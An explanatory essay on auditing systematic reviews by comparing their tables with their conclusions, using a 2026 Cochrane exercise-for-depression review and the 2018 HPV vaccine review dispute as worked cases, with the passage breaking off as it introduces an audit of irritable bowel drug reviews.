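# Auditing systematic reviews by comparing their results tables with their published conclusions

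## What a systematic review contains and how its conclusions can part from its data

In a systematic review, researchers look for all the studies that meet stated criteria on a question, set out what each one found, and summarise the findings by stated methods. Where the results allow it, they also run a meta-analysis, which combines the results of several studies into one number. Doctors, guideline panels and health ministries rely on systematic reviews because few people have time to read all the original studies. For much the same reason, few readers get past the abstract, and those who do sometimes find that the review's tables do not support the abstract's conclusion. An audit is an independent check of that conclusion against the tables, the protocol (the plan the reviewers wrote before they saw the data) and the original studies. In principle, anyone could make the same comparison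 for other documents that summarise many results, such as the system cards in which AI developers describe their own safety tests.

An auditor can only check what the authors disclose. In health research, the standard for disclosure is PRISMA (Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic reviews and Meta-Analyses). In *The PRISMA 2020 statement*, Page, McKenzie and colleagues (2021) list 27 items that authors should report, from the eligibility criteria to where readers can find the data. They also warn against using the list to grade a review's methods. A team can report every item and still have made poor choices, so PRISMA is mainly useful to an auditor for finding information in a review.

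*Exercise for depression* (Clegg, Hill and colleagues, 2026) is a systematic review of whether exercise reduces symptoms in adults with depression, and it serves here as an example to follow from start to finish. Cochrane, an international organisation that produces systematic reviews of health care, published it in January 2026 as an update of a review last revised in 2013. The work seems careful, and several texts summarise the same results for different readers, so they are easy to compare.

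### From the protocol to the data

Review authors use a good deal of judgement to turn a question into a protocol, which fixes the eligibility criteria, outcomes and planned analyses. Cochrane's *Assessing the certainty of evidence* (2021), a set of training slides, places the question, criteria and methods before the search. This order matters because authors who pick an outcome after seeing the results can pick a favourable one. Under PRISMA, authors should say where readers can find the protocol and explain any amendments, so that readers can compare the planned outcomes with the published ones. These often differ. Cochrane's *Bias due to selective inclusion and reporting of outcomes and analyses*, a 2014 review of research on the problem, pooled four studies of 485 Cochrane reviews and estimated that 38% had added, dropped, promoted or demoted at least one outcome. Authors seldom gave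 reasons for the changes. All those reviews are old, so the rate may have changed since.

The search uses the criteria to find records, which are titles and abstracts in databases. Clegg and colleagues searched a specialist register of depression trials up to November 2013 and four general databases from 2013 to November 2023. A reader can rerun a search if the authors publish it in full, and can at least check the dates for gaps. The University of Lancashire's repository has another version of the abstract, in which the register search runs to February 2016 and the database searches start from then. The repository text is probably an earlier draft, but only the full search strategy would show which dates the team used.

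Screening sorts the records into a list of included studies and a list of excluded ones. Two authors did this independently. PRISMA recommends a flow diagram of the counts at each stage, and citations for studies that look eligible but were excluded, with the reasons. A reader who knows the field can look for a familiar trial in both lists. Which studies are included depends heavily on definitions. For example, Cochrane's *Exercise to treat depression yields similar results to therapy and antidepressants*, the press release for the review, mentions that yoga, qigong and stretching fell outside the analysis.

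Counting the trials can also reveal discrepancies. The 2013 version had 39 trials, a figure that still appears on Cochrane's *Is exercise effective for treating depression?*, the review's public web page. The update reports adding 35, which would make 74, but it contains 73. Perhaps the team merged two reports of one trial or excluded a trial it had previously included. There may be nothing wrong, but the list of excluded studies should account for the missing trial.

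The team then extracts the data by reading each report and copying out the numbers. Li, Higgins and Deeks (2024), in *Collecting data*, a chapter of Cochrane's handbook for review authors, stress that the unit is the study, not the report. One trial can produce several articles that share no authors and never cite each other, and a reviewer who fails to link them will count the same patients twice. Extraction also needs rules for choosing among results, because a trial may measure depression on several scales at several times. Clegg and colleagues used each trial's main depression measure. Where a trial tested several amounts of exercise, they used the largest, then repeated the analysis with the lower one. Extraction produces a table with a row of figures for each study, which a reader can check against the original articles. Only 69 of the 73 trials contributed to any meta-analysis, so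 a reader should also be able to identify the other four and find out why they did not contribute.

The team also rates each trial's risk of bias, meaning how likely its design or conduct is to have distorted its result. They base the ratings on the trial's own account of its methods and record them in a grid, which a reader can compare with that account. In 22 of the trials, the organisers had adequately concealed which group the next participant would join. In 31, they analysed people in the groups they were randomly assigned to (intention-to-treat analysis), and in 23, the assessors did not know who had exercised. The participants always knew, so the team judged every trial to be at high risk of performance bias, the distortion that arises when people know which treatment they are getting or giving.

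### The pooled estimate and its confidence interval

Trials of depression use different questionnaires, so reviewers convert each result into a standardised mean difference (SMD). This is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. An SMD of −0.5 means the exercisers ended up, on average, half a standard deviation less depressed than the comparison group.

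A pooled estimate is a weighted average of these results. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, describe the usual weighting, the inverse-variance method. Let y be a study's result and SE its standard error, which measures how much the result would vary if researchers repeated the study with fresh participants. Then, adding up (Σ) over all the studies:

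- weight of a study: w = 1/SE²
- pooled estimate = Σwy / Σw
- standard error of the pooled estimate = 1/√Σw

A study with half the standard error of another gets four times the weight. Each added study increases Σw and reduces the pooled standard error, which is why pooling is attractive. Double counting is harmful for the same reason, because a trial entered twice makes the result look more precise without adding any patients. These formulas assume that all the trials estimate the same effect. A random-effects meta-analysis drops that assumption and adds the variance between trials to each SE² before inverting it, which makes the weights more equal and usually widens the confidence interval.

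The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. It is roughly the range of effects compatible with the data. More precisely, the procedure that produces it would capture the true value 95 times in 100 if researchers could repeat the whole process and only chance affected the results. For the 57 trials that compared exercise with no treatment or a control, Clegg and colleagues report a pooled SMD of −0.67, with an interval from −0.82 to −0.52. The interval extends 0.15 on either side of the estimate, so the standard error must be about 0.08.

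A forest plot shows all this. Each study has a row, with a block marking its result and a horizontal line showing its confidence interval. The block's area shows the study's weight, and a diamond at the bottom marks the pooled estimate. A reader can check that every trial that belongs in the comparison has a row, that the figures match the extraction table, and that the label "favours exercise" is on the correct side.

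The confidence interval does not account for bias. An archived edition of the Cochrane handbook explains that the interval reflects random error, while systematic error would lead repeated studies to the wrong answer on average. Fifty-seven trials that each slightly overstate the benefit of exercise will produce a narrow interval around an overstated estimate. Clegg and colleagues tested for this by pooling only the seven trials with adequate concealment, intention-to-treat analysis and blinded assessors. The SMD shrank to −0.46, about two thirds of the headline effect, with an interval from −0.88 to −0.04, which comes close to zero.

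### From the summary-of-findings table to the press release

The summary-of-findings table lists the main pooled results with a rating of how far to trust them. Cochrane assigns these ratings using a system called GRADE. *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) gives the system's four levels (high, moderate, low and very low) and the five considerations behind them: risk of bias, inconsistency between studies, indirectness, imprecision and publication bias. The evidence on exercise against a control was rated low, and the long-term evidence for that comparison, from nine trials, was rated very low. The comparison with psychological therapy, from ten trials that found almost no difference, was rated moderate, and the comparison with antidepressants, from five trials, was rated low.

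Clegg and colleagues carry these ratings into their verbs. Exercise "may" reduce symptoms (low certainty), and there is "probably" little difference from therapy (moderate certainty). A reader can therefore check a single word against the table, and it pays to do so in the abstract above all. van Hoesel, in *A Brief Overview of Spin*, cites a survey in which 98.6% of health academics and researchers read the abstract first. The texts about this review differ on exactly such points:

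| Text | Trials in review | Exercise against control | Best-conducted trials | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published abstract, Clegg and colleagues | 73 | −0.67, low certainty | −0.46 | "may be moderately more effective" |
| Repository abstract, Clegg and colleagues | 73 | −0.67, low certainty | −0.46 | "is moderately more effective" |
| Web page, plain-language summary, Cochrane | 73 | no figure | not mentioned | "may be moderately effective" |
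| Web page, "Main results", Cochrane | 39 | −0.62 | −0.18, not significant | "a moderate clinical effect" |
| Press release, Cochrane | 73 | no figure or rating | not mentioned | "can have a moderate benefit" |

The web page's plain-language summary describes 73 studies, but the main results a few paragraphs further down begin with 39. Those results are almost certainly left over from the previous version, since *Exercise, Physical Activity, and Sedentary Behavior in the Treatment of Depression*, which predates the update, quotes the same −0.62 from 35 trials. The mismatch was there in June 2026 and still there in September. It matters to readers because the old figures show no clear effect of exercise in the best trials, while the new ones show a modest effect.

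The plain-language summary also contains a smaller error. It describes the risk of bias as high in "some" of the studies, but the review's authors judged all of them to be at high risk of performance bias.

Cochrane's press release kept the moderate rating for the comparison with therapy and, in its opening paragraph, the low rating for the comparison with antidepressants. It left out the low rating for exercise against a control and the smaller effect in the best trials. The release did quote Clegg saying that one large, well-conducted trial is better than many small, poor ones, but it still leaves readers more confident in the main result than the table warrants. The news service HealthDay (2026) then reported that exercise might help depressed people as much as therapy.

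### Publication bias, selective reporting, error and spin

People often run together four different reasons why a review's conclusion may be wrong.

Publication bias arises when a study's results influence whether researchers publish it. Reviewers can search impeccably and still miss unpublished studies. Their tables won't reveal the omission, so an auditor has to check sources outside the review, such as trial registers.

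Selective reporting means choosing what to include or report based on what the results show. Trial authors do it when they measure five outcomes and publish only the two that showed a benefit. Reviewers can do it too, by choosing among a trial's several results or by dropping a planned outcome from the review. *ROB-ME*, a tool for judging the risk of bias from missing evidence, covers both unpublished studies and individual results that authors withheld from published ones. Cochrane's *Bias due to missing results in a synthesis* (2021), another set of training slides, warns that this bias can make effects look too small as well as too large.

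Errors can be honest mistakes, such as mistyping a standard deviation, failing to notice that two articles describe the same trial, or leaving old text on a web page.

Spin is reporting that leads readers to a view of the results that the results do not support. It can occur when every number in the review is correct. Van Hoesel notes that researchers do not regard spin in scientific writing as necessarily a conscious choice, in contrast to spin in politics. (Researchers have classified its forms, which matter when one reads a conclusion line by line.)

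A mismatch between a review's tables and its conclusion shows that at least one of them is wrong or incomplete, but not which of these causes produced it. The leftover results on the Cochrane page, for example, make exercise look weaker than the new review does, so nobody keen to promote exercise would have chosen them. Even a pattern across many reviews is poor evidence about any one team's intentions. In the 2014 Cochrane review of changed outcomes, authors were 1.43 times as likely to add or promote an outcome when its result was statistically significant, but the interval (0.71 to 2.85) is compatible with no link. The evidence on abstracts was firmer. Authors were 2.66 times as likely to report a primary outcome completely in the abstract when it was significant (1.81 to 3.90), which is good evidence of a tendency across reviews.

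An auditor can usually identify where a review went wrong long before knowing why, so it makes sense to sort failures by where they occur.

A review may omit an eligible study, outcome or result, either entirely or from the analysis it belongs in. The missing result's w and y then drop out of both sums in the inverse-variance formula. How much the estimate changes depends on the study's weight and on how far its result lay from the average. Leaving out a large trial that agrees with the rest barely changes the estimate, but it widens the confidence interval.

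A review may include a study but put it in the wrong group or comparison, or reverse the direction of its result. Reversing a result can do more harm than omitting the study, because a trial that agreed with the others then counts against them at full weight. Categories can also change between versions of a review. In 2013 the group of best-conducted exercise trials contained six trials with 464 participants, and in 2026 it contained seven with 447. Adding a trial cannot reduce the number of participants, so the reviewers must have re-rated at least one trial or recounted its participants. Either change may be proper, and an auditor can check by comparing the risk-of-bias grids of the two versions.

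A conclusion can also fail to follow from tables that are complete and correctly sorted. Recalculating the pooled estimate will not expose this, because both versions of the exercise abstract report −0.67 with low certainty, though one uses "may be" in its conclusion and the other uses "is". The auditor has to compare the conclusion's wording with the certainty rating.

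## Studies, outcomes and results that are left out

An auditor can search trial registers for missing studies, check the review's protocol for outcomes that the reviewers planned to report but didn't, and read the original trial reports for results that they left out.

### Eligible studies

Reviewers can miss unpublished trials, as well as published ones that a database indexed badly or whose reports use unusual terms. An auditor starts with the review's lists of included and excluded studies, then looks for other candidates in trial registers, where researchers are supposed to enter a trial before recruiting anyone, and so before they know its results. Each entry has a number that the auditor can look for in the two lists. If the trial is on the excluded list, the auditor compares the stated reason with the eligibility criteria. If it is on neither list, the auditor has to work out whether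 it met the criteria, whether it had finished by the date of the search and whether the reviewers could have obtained its results.

Another review of the same question is also a good place to find studies that may have been left out. In *The art and science of study identification*, Rosen and Suhami (2016) compared two reviews of ways to protect children from tobacco smoke, published a week apart in March 2014. Rosen led one of the reviews and Suhami ran its search. Baxi and colleagues wrote the other for Cochrane. Together the reviews included 61 studies, but only 26 appeared in both.

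Most of the other 35 studies were not left out by mistake. The other team had found and rejected 20 of them. In 23 cases, the study was left out because the two reviews differed in scope (9 studies), in the outcomes they covered (8) or in whether they accepted studies with incomplete data (6). For example, Rosen's review covered parents of children up to the age of six, while Baxi's went up to twelve.

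In seven cases, one team's search missed the study. Baxi's team searched only the MEDLINE part of the PubMed database, so it missed two PubMed articles that were not yet in MEDLINE. Rosen's team missed the other five studies, including a randomised trial that a filter for randomised trials screened out because it had been described as a "prospective follow-up Pilot study". In two further cases, the teams interpreted the same criterion differently. Baxi's team rejected one trial because reducing children's exposure to smoke was not a primary objective, although it was an explicit goal in the paper's introduction. The remaining three cases were mixed or unclear.

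Perhaps nine of the 35 absences came from a faulty search or a debatable judgement. Rosen and Suhami were assessing their own work, but they attributed most of the search failures to themselves, which makes their account more believable. They thought the reviews reached different conclusions because the teams combined the results differently, not because they had different studies.

Other comparisons suggest that incomplete searches are common. Rosen and Suhami cite a comparison of 17 sets of reviews on shared topics, in which the included studies differed by more than half in ten sets. They also cite an audit in which six of eight meta-analyses of irritable bowel treatments had missed relevant studies. An auditor who finds a study in one review but not in another therefore has good reason to suspect an omission, but still has to check the study against the criteria of the review that lacks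 it.

### Outcomes that change after the protocol

To find missing outcomes, an auditor lists the protocol's outcomes beside the published ones and marks each as unchanged, dropped, added, promoted from secondary to primary, or demoted. The auditor then checks whether the changes were declared and, where there is a meta-analysis, whether the outcomes that gained prominence had more favourable results.

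Pandis, Fleming and colleagues (2015), in *Discrepancies in Outcome Reporting Exist Between Protocols and Published Oral Health Cochrane*, compared the outcomes in the protocol with those in the published review for all 152 eligible reviews that Cochrane's oral health group had published by November 2014. The Cochrane Library had protocols for 116 of them, and the group supplied the other 36. Two researchers independently extracted the outcomes. They found at least one change to the outcomes in 69 reviews (45%).

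| Change from the protocol | Reviews affected, primary outcomes | Reviews affected, secondary outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 15 (9.9%) | 19 (12.5%) |
| Added | 28 (18.4%) | 47 (30.9%) |
| Demoted or promoted | 17 demoted (11.2%) | 3 promoted (2.0%) |

Additions were more common than omissions, and they may be harmless. Over a decade, researchers can learn that an outcome matters to patients, and a review would be worse if it ignored this. Only 34% of reviews that had never been updated differed from their protocols, compared with 59% of those updated once and 89% of those updated at least twice, which fits that explanation. Some of the demotions may be artefacts. A third of the protocols did not say which outcomes were primary, so Pandis and colleagues counted the first three listed as primary. If the reviewers later labelled one of those three as secondary, it would count as a demotion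 even if they had never considered it primary.

The lack of disclosure is harder to excuse, because Cochrane has required authors to declare changes from the protocol since 2008. Authors declared them in only 10 of the 69 reviews, and did not always explain them. In an earlier study that Pandis and colleagues cite, review authors acknowledged the changes in 6% of 64 altered reviews. Cochrane's editorial unit began screening for undeclared changes in 2013, so newer reviews may do better.

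The abstract of the oral health study could itself mislead a reader. It gives the rate of disclosure as "14.5% reviews", which sounds like 14.5% of the 152 reviews. The figure is 10 out of 69, or 6.6% of the 152. The discussion also gives 45% as the rate for primary outcomes, but the table gives 31%. An auditor should take the figures from the tables.

Pandis and colleagues could examine only 49 meta-analyses to see whether reviewers had changed outcomes because of the results. The result was statistically significant for 16 of 24 unchanged primary outcomes, 4 of 9 demoted ones and 9 of 16 that were promoted or new. If reviewers were favouring significant results, one would expect promoted and new outcomes to be significant more often than unchanged ones, but they were significant slightly less often. They were significant more often than demoted ones, by a ratio of 1.19, but the confidence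 interval runs from 0.65 to 2.16. The sample is too small to rule out either no selection or a good deal of it.

In the larger 2014 Cochrane methodology review, led by Matthew Page, the rate of changed outcomes was 38%, and the motive for the changes was again unclear.

### One result chosen from several

Even when a trial is in the review and the outcome matches the protocol, reviewers still have to choose which result to use. A trial may have measured depression on two scales at three times, and analysed each measurement both for everyone randomised and for only those who completed treatment. That gives 12 possible results, and the reviewers need one for the forest plot.

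The choice of which trial results to include can change a meta-analysis's pooled estimate a great deal. *An empirical investigation of the potential impact of selective inclusion of results* (Page, McKenzie and colleagues, 2013) describes a study in which Tendal and colleagues extracted every result that the review protocols allowed from 83 trials in 19 Cochrane meta-analyses. In 18 of the 19 meta-analyses, at least one trial offered a choice of scale, time point or treatment group. Tendal's team then simulated the pooled estimates that different choices would have produced. The typical gap between the smallest and largest estimates was 0.40 standard deviations, and in one meta-analysis it was 0.91. For comparison, the effect of exercise on depression in the best-conducted trials was 0.46.

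Reviewers can remove most of this freedom by ranking the options in the protocol, for instance by committing to use the Hamilton scale wherever a trial reports it. In Tendal's sample, every protocol named the acceptable scales but none ranked them. Eight protocols named acceptable time points, and one of the eight ranked them. These protocols date from before 2006, and Cochrane has since asked for more detail.

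Page and colleagues devised the Potential Bias Index to test whether reviewers' choices lean in one direction. For each trial, the auditor lists all the eligible results from smallest to largest and notes where the chosen one falls. If a trial has n eligible results and the chosen one has rank X, its location is (X − 1)/(n − 1), which is 0 for the smallest result and 1 for the largest. The index is the average location, giving more weight to trials that offered more choice:

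- PBI = Σ[n × (X − 1)/(n − 1)] / Σn

The auditor leaves out trials with only one eligible result, because the reviewers had no choice to make. The index is 1 if the reviewers always chose the largest result, 0 if they always chose the smallest, and 0.5 on average if they chose at random.

Suppose that a meta-analysis contains three trials with the following invented results, in standard deviations, with larger numbers meaning more benefit:

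| Trial | Eligible results | Chosen | Rank | Location | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20, 0.35, 0.50 | 0.50 | 3 of 3 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 0.10, 0.25, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60 | 0.45 | 4 of 5 | 0.75 | 5 |
| C | 0.30, 0.40 | 0.30 | 1 of 2 | 0 | 2 |

The index is (3 × 1 + 5 × 0.75 + 2 × 0)/(3 + 5 + 2), or 0.675. The choices lean towards larger effects, but three trials are far too few to rule out chance. Of the 30 ways to pick one result from each trial, 8 give an index at least this high, so picking at random would produce one 27% of the time.

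The index measures only rank, so it does not show how much the pooled estimate moved. To measure that, Page and colleagues proposed calculating the estimate for every possible combination of results and comparing the published one with the median. If the three invented trials have equal weight, the 30 possible estimates run from 0.20 to 0.50, with a median of 0.35. The reviewers' choices give 0.42, adding 0.07 to the apparent benefit.

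A high index does not show that reviewers looked at the results before choosing among them. If more exercise works better, Clegg and colleagues' rule of taking the largest amount tested will raise the index, even if the team set that rule before seeing any data. The index also covers only the results that trial authors chose to publish. If they measured depression on a third scale and never mentioned it, the auditor cannot rank that result.

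### A matrix of studies and outcomes

To find results that trial authors withheld, an auditor can draw a table with a row for each study and a column for each result the review needs, then account for every empty cell. ROB-ME uses such a table to judge the risk of bias in a whole meta-analysis. ORBIT (Outcome Reporting Bias in Trials), an older project, provides detailed categories for outcomes that a trial report leaves out or reports only in part.

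The auditor first looks for evidence that the researchers measured the outcome, in the trial's protocol, its register entry or the methods section of the article. If they clearly did not, the gap is harmless. If they measured and analysed it but reported only that the difference was "not significant", the gap is suspicious, because the reviewers cannot pool a result without numbers and the missing result is probably an unfavourable one. The difficult cases are those where the authors never mention an outcome that almost everyone in the field measures. ORBIT asks for a clinical judgement about whether they probably measured it. A matrix for four invented exercise trials might look like this:

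| Trial | Depression at end of treatment | Depression six months later | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Available | Available | Available |
| B | Available | Suspiciously missing: planned in the register entry, absent from the article | Available |
| C | Available | Missing: the trial ended with the treatment | Unclear: no protocol to check |
| D | Suspiciously missing: reported only as "not significant" | Missing: the trial ended with the treatment | Available |

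The pattern down a column matters more than any one cell. If 18 of the 20 trials that measured an outcome reported it, the other two would have to be large or very different to change the pooled estimate. If only five reported it, the estimate could be badly wrong. Auditors using ROB-ME therefore consider both how many results are suspiciously missing and how much those results could change the estimate.

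The long-term results in the exercise review are worth checking this way. The review includes 57 trials of exercise against a control, but has long-term results from only nine. Perhaps nearly all the other 48 stopped when the treatment did, in which case there is no reason to suspect missing results. But if a dozen of them planned a follow-up and never published it, the long-term estimate is even less reliable than its rating of very low certainty implies. An auditor could use the register entries to find out whether follow-ups were planned.

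Researchers can disagree about what a review has left out. In 2018, several experienced researchers tried to count the trials missing from one Cochrane review and got very different answers.

### The dispute over the HPV vaccine review

Human papillomavirus (HPV) causes most cervical cancers. In May 2018 Cochrane published *Prophylactic vaccination against human papillomaviruses to prevent cervical cancer and its precursors*, a review of 26 HPV vaccine trials with 73,428 participants. Its authors concluded that the vaccines prevent precancerous cervical changes, but that the trials were too small and too short to measure the effect on cancer itself.

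In July, Lars Jørgensen, Peter Gøtzsche and Tom Jefferson claimed in *BMJ Evidence-Based Medicine* that the reviewers had missed "nearly half of the eligible trials". They had compiled an index of HPV vaccine trials for their own review and had sent it to the Cochrane editors that January. They counted 20 eligible trials in the index that the Cochrane review had left out, which would bring the total to 46. The 42 of these whose size they knew had 121,704 participants in total.

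Cochrane's chief editors, Tovey and Soares-Weiser, replied in September in *Cochrane's Editor in Chief responds to BMJ EBM article criticizing HPV review*. They accepted that the reviewers had missed "a small number of studies" by concentrating on articles in scientific journals, but denied that they had missed nearly half. They said that adding the missing data made little or no difference to the main outcome. Their full report identified five completed trials with 5,267 women, plus a trial of a newer version of the vaccine with another 924.

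In *Response to Cochrane editors*, Jørgensen, Gøtzsche and Jefferson (2018) revised their count of the women missing from the review. They had compared the study names in their index with those in an appendix to the review. The Cochrane reviewers had invented their own labels, such as "Immunobridging (ph3,2v)", so some trials that seemed to be absent were in the reference list. The critics also admitted that they had forgotten to subtract the men in three of the trials. They now put the shortfall at 25,550 women, or 35% of the number in the review.

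The new figure matches their trial-by-trial list, published with BMJ's *The Cochrane HPV vaccine review was incomplete and ignored important evidence*. The list marks 11 trials as eligible, with 25,550 participants in total. But 20,515 of those women, or 80%, were in a single trial, HPV-040.

| Count | Trials added to the 26 | Participants added to the 73,428 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critics, July 2018 | 20 | 48,276 (including some men; four trials of unknown size) | 66% |
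| Cochrane's editors, September 2018 | 6 | 6,191 | 8% |
| Critics' recount, September 2018 | 11 | 25,550 | 35% |
| Critics' recount without HPV-040 | 10 | 5,035 | 7% |

The two sides' totals differ greatly only when HPV-040 is included, so most of the argument about missing women depends on whether that trial met the eligibility criteria.

### How the eligibility criteria decided the count

The Cochrane authors restricted their review to phase II and phase III trials, which test a treatment before regulators approve it. They found HPV-040 but excluded it as a phase IV trial, a type that usually studies a treatment already in use. The critics counted it because the manufacturer's clinical study report, a long internal document on the trial's methods and results, describes it as "phase III/IV".

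In *Correcting the Record On That Critique of the Cochrane HPV Vaccine Review* on PLOS Blogs, Hilda Bastian, a founding member of Cochrane who had since left, found that the public trial register, the manufacturer's register and the published article all describe HPV-040 as a phase IV trial. On that evidence the exclusion seems right, or at least a fair reading of the rule. One could still argue that it is a bad rule because it excludes 20,515 women over a label, but that would be a criticism of the protocol and would not make HPV-040 an omitted study.

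The Cochrane reviewers also deliberately excluded two of the other ten trials, because they could not get separate results for women and men. The critics replied that the European Medicines Agency held those results and would supply them. The critics have a better case here, since the trials fitted the question and the data existed, but the two trials included only 1,339 women. The reviewers had simply missed or not used the other eight trials, which included 3,696 women, or 5% of the number in the review.

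Even the uncontested part of the count is inconsistent. The critics' list marks five trials with 3,029 women as added by Cochrane's editors, but the critics' own summary of the editors' report gives six trials with 6,191 women. Both sides could have avoided much of this confusion by publishing a list of trials with register numbers at the start, but the critics' original article had no such list.

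Heneghan and Onakpoya, editors of the journal that had published the critique, then put the number of additional eligible trials at 16 in *Editors' Review of BMJ EBM's Analysis of Cochrane's HPV Systematic Review*. They started with 21 candidates and removed one that was unlikely to be eligible and four that were already in the review. But the critics had marked five of the remaining 16 as only "possibly eligible", and had no participant numbers for three of those five. Heneghan and Onakpoya also proposed to keep the statement that "nearly half of the trials and possibly half of the participants" were missing, which the recount does not support. Without the five uncertain trials, the other 11 would be 30% of a total of 37, and 25,550 women would be 26% of a total of 98,978.

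None of the people who counted the missing trials was neutral. Tovey and Soares-Weiser were defending their organisation's work. Heneghan declared that he had written 16 articles with Jefferson and shared a research grant with him. Bastian had led a 2009 assessment of the vaccines, with findings much like those of the Cochrane review. Her count of eight missed trials and three contested exclusions nonetheless fits the critics' own list best. The journal took 18 months to issue a correction, and it kept the figure of 16.

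### What still divided the two sides

The critics' complaints about harms did not depend on how many trials were missing. Four trials in the review were absent from one or both of its analyses of serious adverse events (broadly, deaths, hospital stays and other grave medical problems). One of them, HPV-023, had 20 such cases among 224 women in the vaccine group and 11 among 213 in the comparison group. In a matrix, these would be cells where the trial authors had supplied a result that the reviewers did not use.

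The reviewers may have had reasons for leaving these trials out. HPV-023 and HPV-063 were follow-ups of earlier trials, so adding them carelessly could count the same women twice. Heneghan and Onakpoya suggested that a third trial might have been left out because its comparison group did not fit the analysis. The four trials together had 37 cases among 1,116 vaccinated women and 32 or 33 among 1,108 others. The fuller of the review's two analyses already contained 4,758 cases, so the extra ones could hardly have changed the result, but the reviewers should have explained the omissions.

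The critics also overstated how many serious adverse events were missing from the published article on PATRICIA, a trial with more than 18,000 women. They said the article contained only 1,400 of the 2,028 events in the public register. But they got 2,028 by adding up the register's rows for each type of illness, which counts a woman twice if she had both anaemia and a fracture. The register also gives the number of women with at least one event, which was 835 in the vaccine group and 829 in the comparison group, or about 9% of each. The Cochrane reviewers had used those figures in their fuller analysis. The 2009 article still left out 264 of these women, probably because it covered a shorter follow-up, since a 2012 article on the same trial reported all 1,664.

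The critics had a stronger point about three other large trials, FUTURE I, II and III. These followed women for up to four years but reported serious adverse events only for the 14 days after each of three injections, about 3% of that time. The Cochrane review nevertheless rated the risk of reporting bias as low. A better search would not have helped, because the results were missing from articles the reviewers had already found. Heneghan and Onakpoya noted that Cochrane's editors had not addressed the substance of this objection.

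The two sides also disagreed about the word "placebo". Most women in the comparison groups received either another vaccine or the HPV vaccine's adjuvant, an aluminium compound that strengthens the immune response. The Cochrane review defined its use of "placebo" in the abstract but used the word without qualification in the summary-of-findings table. Tovey and Soares-Weiser considered the description accurate. The critics thought it hid the trials' inability to detect any harm that the adjuvant caused in both groups.

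The dispute also covered the protocol, which made invasive cervical cancer a primary outcome and committed the Cochrane reviewers to asking trial authors for data missing from the articles. According to Jørgensen and colleagues, the reviewers never asked about cancer. The review's explanation, that the trials were too small and too short to show an effect on cancer, is reasonable, and a request might have produced nothing useful. But the request was part of the plan, so a comparison of protocol and publication should record its omission.

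Much of this stemmed from a disagreement about sources. The critics wanted reviewers to use clinical study reports instead of journal articles because the reports contain far more detail about harms. They later assembled nearly 60,000 pages of these reports for their own review. Bastian (2020), in *What the systematic review of HPV vaccine clinical study reports does*, argued that the result showed the risks of relying too heavily on such reports. Reviewers who use them instead of articles can introduce omissions of their own, because some trials have no report, however many pages are available for others.

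### What Cochrane concluded in 2025

How well the 2018 reviewers searched for studies does not determine how well the HPV vaccines work. In November 2025, two new reviews replaced the old evidence with a much larger body of evidence. Cochrane's *New research confirms HPV vaccination prevents cervical cancer* describes their findings as strong and consistent evidence that the vaccines prevent cervical cancer and precancerous changes.

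One of the reviews covered 60 studies from randomised trials, with 157,414 participants. It included men as well as women, so its total is not directly comparable with the 2018 total of 73,428 participants. *HPV vaccine safe and reduces risk of cervical cancer*, a summary from Ireland's health service (HSE), reports that the review found high-certainty evidence that the vaccines do not increase the risk of serious adverse events.

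The trials could not settle whether vaccination prevents cancer, which can take many years to develop, as Hanna Bergman, a lead author, acknowledged in University of Exeter's *New research confirms HPV vaccination prevents cervical cancer*. The evidence on cancer comes from the second review, which gathered 225 observational studies with more than 132 million people, from 46 countries according to CIDRAP's *HPV vaccines provide strong protection against cervical cancer, 2 new reviews suggest*. Vaccinated people had a 63% lower risk of cervical cancer overall, and those vaccinated by the age of 16 had an 80% lower risk. Observational studies can mislead when vaccinated and unvaccinated people differ in other ways, such as how often they attend screening, but an 80% reduction would be hard to explain by such differences alone.

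## Studies placed in the wrong category

Reviewers can find every eligible study and still misclassify some of them. A misclassified inclusion is a study that reviewers should have excluded, or that they counted in the wrong group, comparison or direction. It can be harder to spot than an omission because the study appears in the list of included studies.

### How a misplaced study changes the result

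Reviews sometimes include an ineligible study. A review of exercise for adults with depression, for example, might include a trial whose participants were tired but not depressed. The pooled estimate then moves towards that trial's result. The shift equals the trial's share of the total weight multiplied by the difference between its result and the average of the others. The confidence interval usually narrows too.

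An eligible study can also end up in the wrong comparison or subgroup. If reviewers file a trial of exercise against no treatment under "exercise versus therapy", the trial will be missing from one forest plot and wrongly included in another. Both estimates change, but the number of trials in the review stays the same, so an auditor who only counts trials will miss the error.

Reviewers may also code a result with the wrong sign or as the wrong outcome. A high score can mean severe depression on one questionnaire and good mood on another, and reviewers can easily forget to reverse one of them. A reversed sign moves the pooled estimate by twice the study's result multiplied by its share of the weight. Entering an anxiety score as a depression score could move the estimate in either direction.

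Finally, reviewers can count the same participants twice. They may compare two exercise groups with a single control group and count the control group each time, or fail to link articles about the same trial. *How explicable are differences between reviews* (Woodman, Thomas and Dickson, 2012) links 15 articles to three large community health programmes, with one article belonging to two of them.

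An invented example shows the size of these effects. Four trials compare exercise with no treatment, and their results are 0.60, 0.40, 0.30 and −0.10 standard deviations, where a positive number means exercise helped. Each result has a standard error of 0.20, so all four get the same weight.

| Coding | Pooled estimate | 95% confidence interval | Trials for and against exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
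| Correct | 0.30 | 0.10 to 0.50 | 3 and 1 |
| An ineligible trial with a result of 0.80 gets in | 0.40 | 0.22 to 0.58 | 4 and 1 |
| The 0.60 trial goes into another comparison | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.43 | 2 and 1 |
| The 0.40 trial gets the wrong sign | 0.10 | −0.10 to 0.30 | 2 and 2 |
| The 0.60 trial goes in twice | 0.36 | 0.18 to 0.54 | 4 and 1 |

Any one of these mistakes changes the estimate by at least a fifth, and two of them make a statistically significant benefit disappear. With 57 trials instead of four, a single mistake would usually change the result much less.

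A count of studies "for" and "against" gives every study one vote, whatever its size. Reversing the sign of a tiny trial's result of 0.02 would hardly affect the pooled estimate, but it would move one vote to the other side. If a review relies on such a count, an auditor has to check the direction of the small studies as carefully as that of the large ones.

### Eight reviews of irritable bowel drugs

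The audit of irritable bowel reviews that Rosen and Suhami cited on missing studies also looked for studies that did not belong. In *Errors in the conduct of systematic reviews of pharmacological interventions* (2010), Ford and colleagues searched for every systematic review of drugs for the condition published up to June 2008 and found 13 that seemed relevant. Eight had extracted dichotomous data, meaning results with two possible values, such as improved or not improved.

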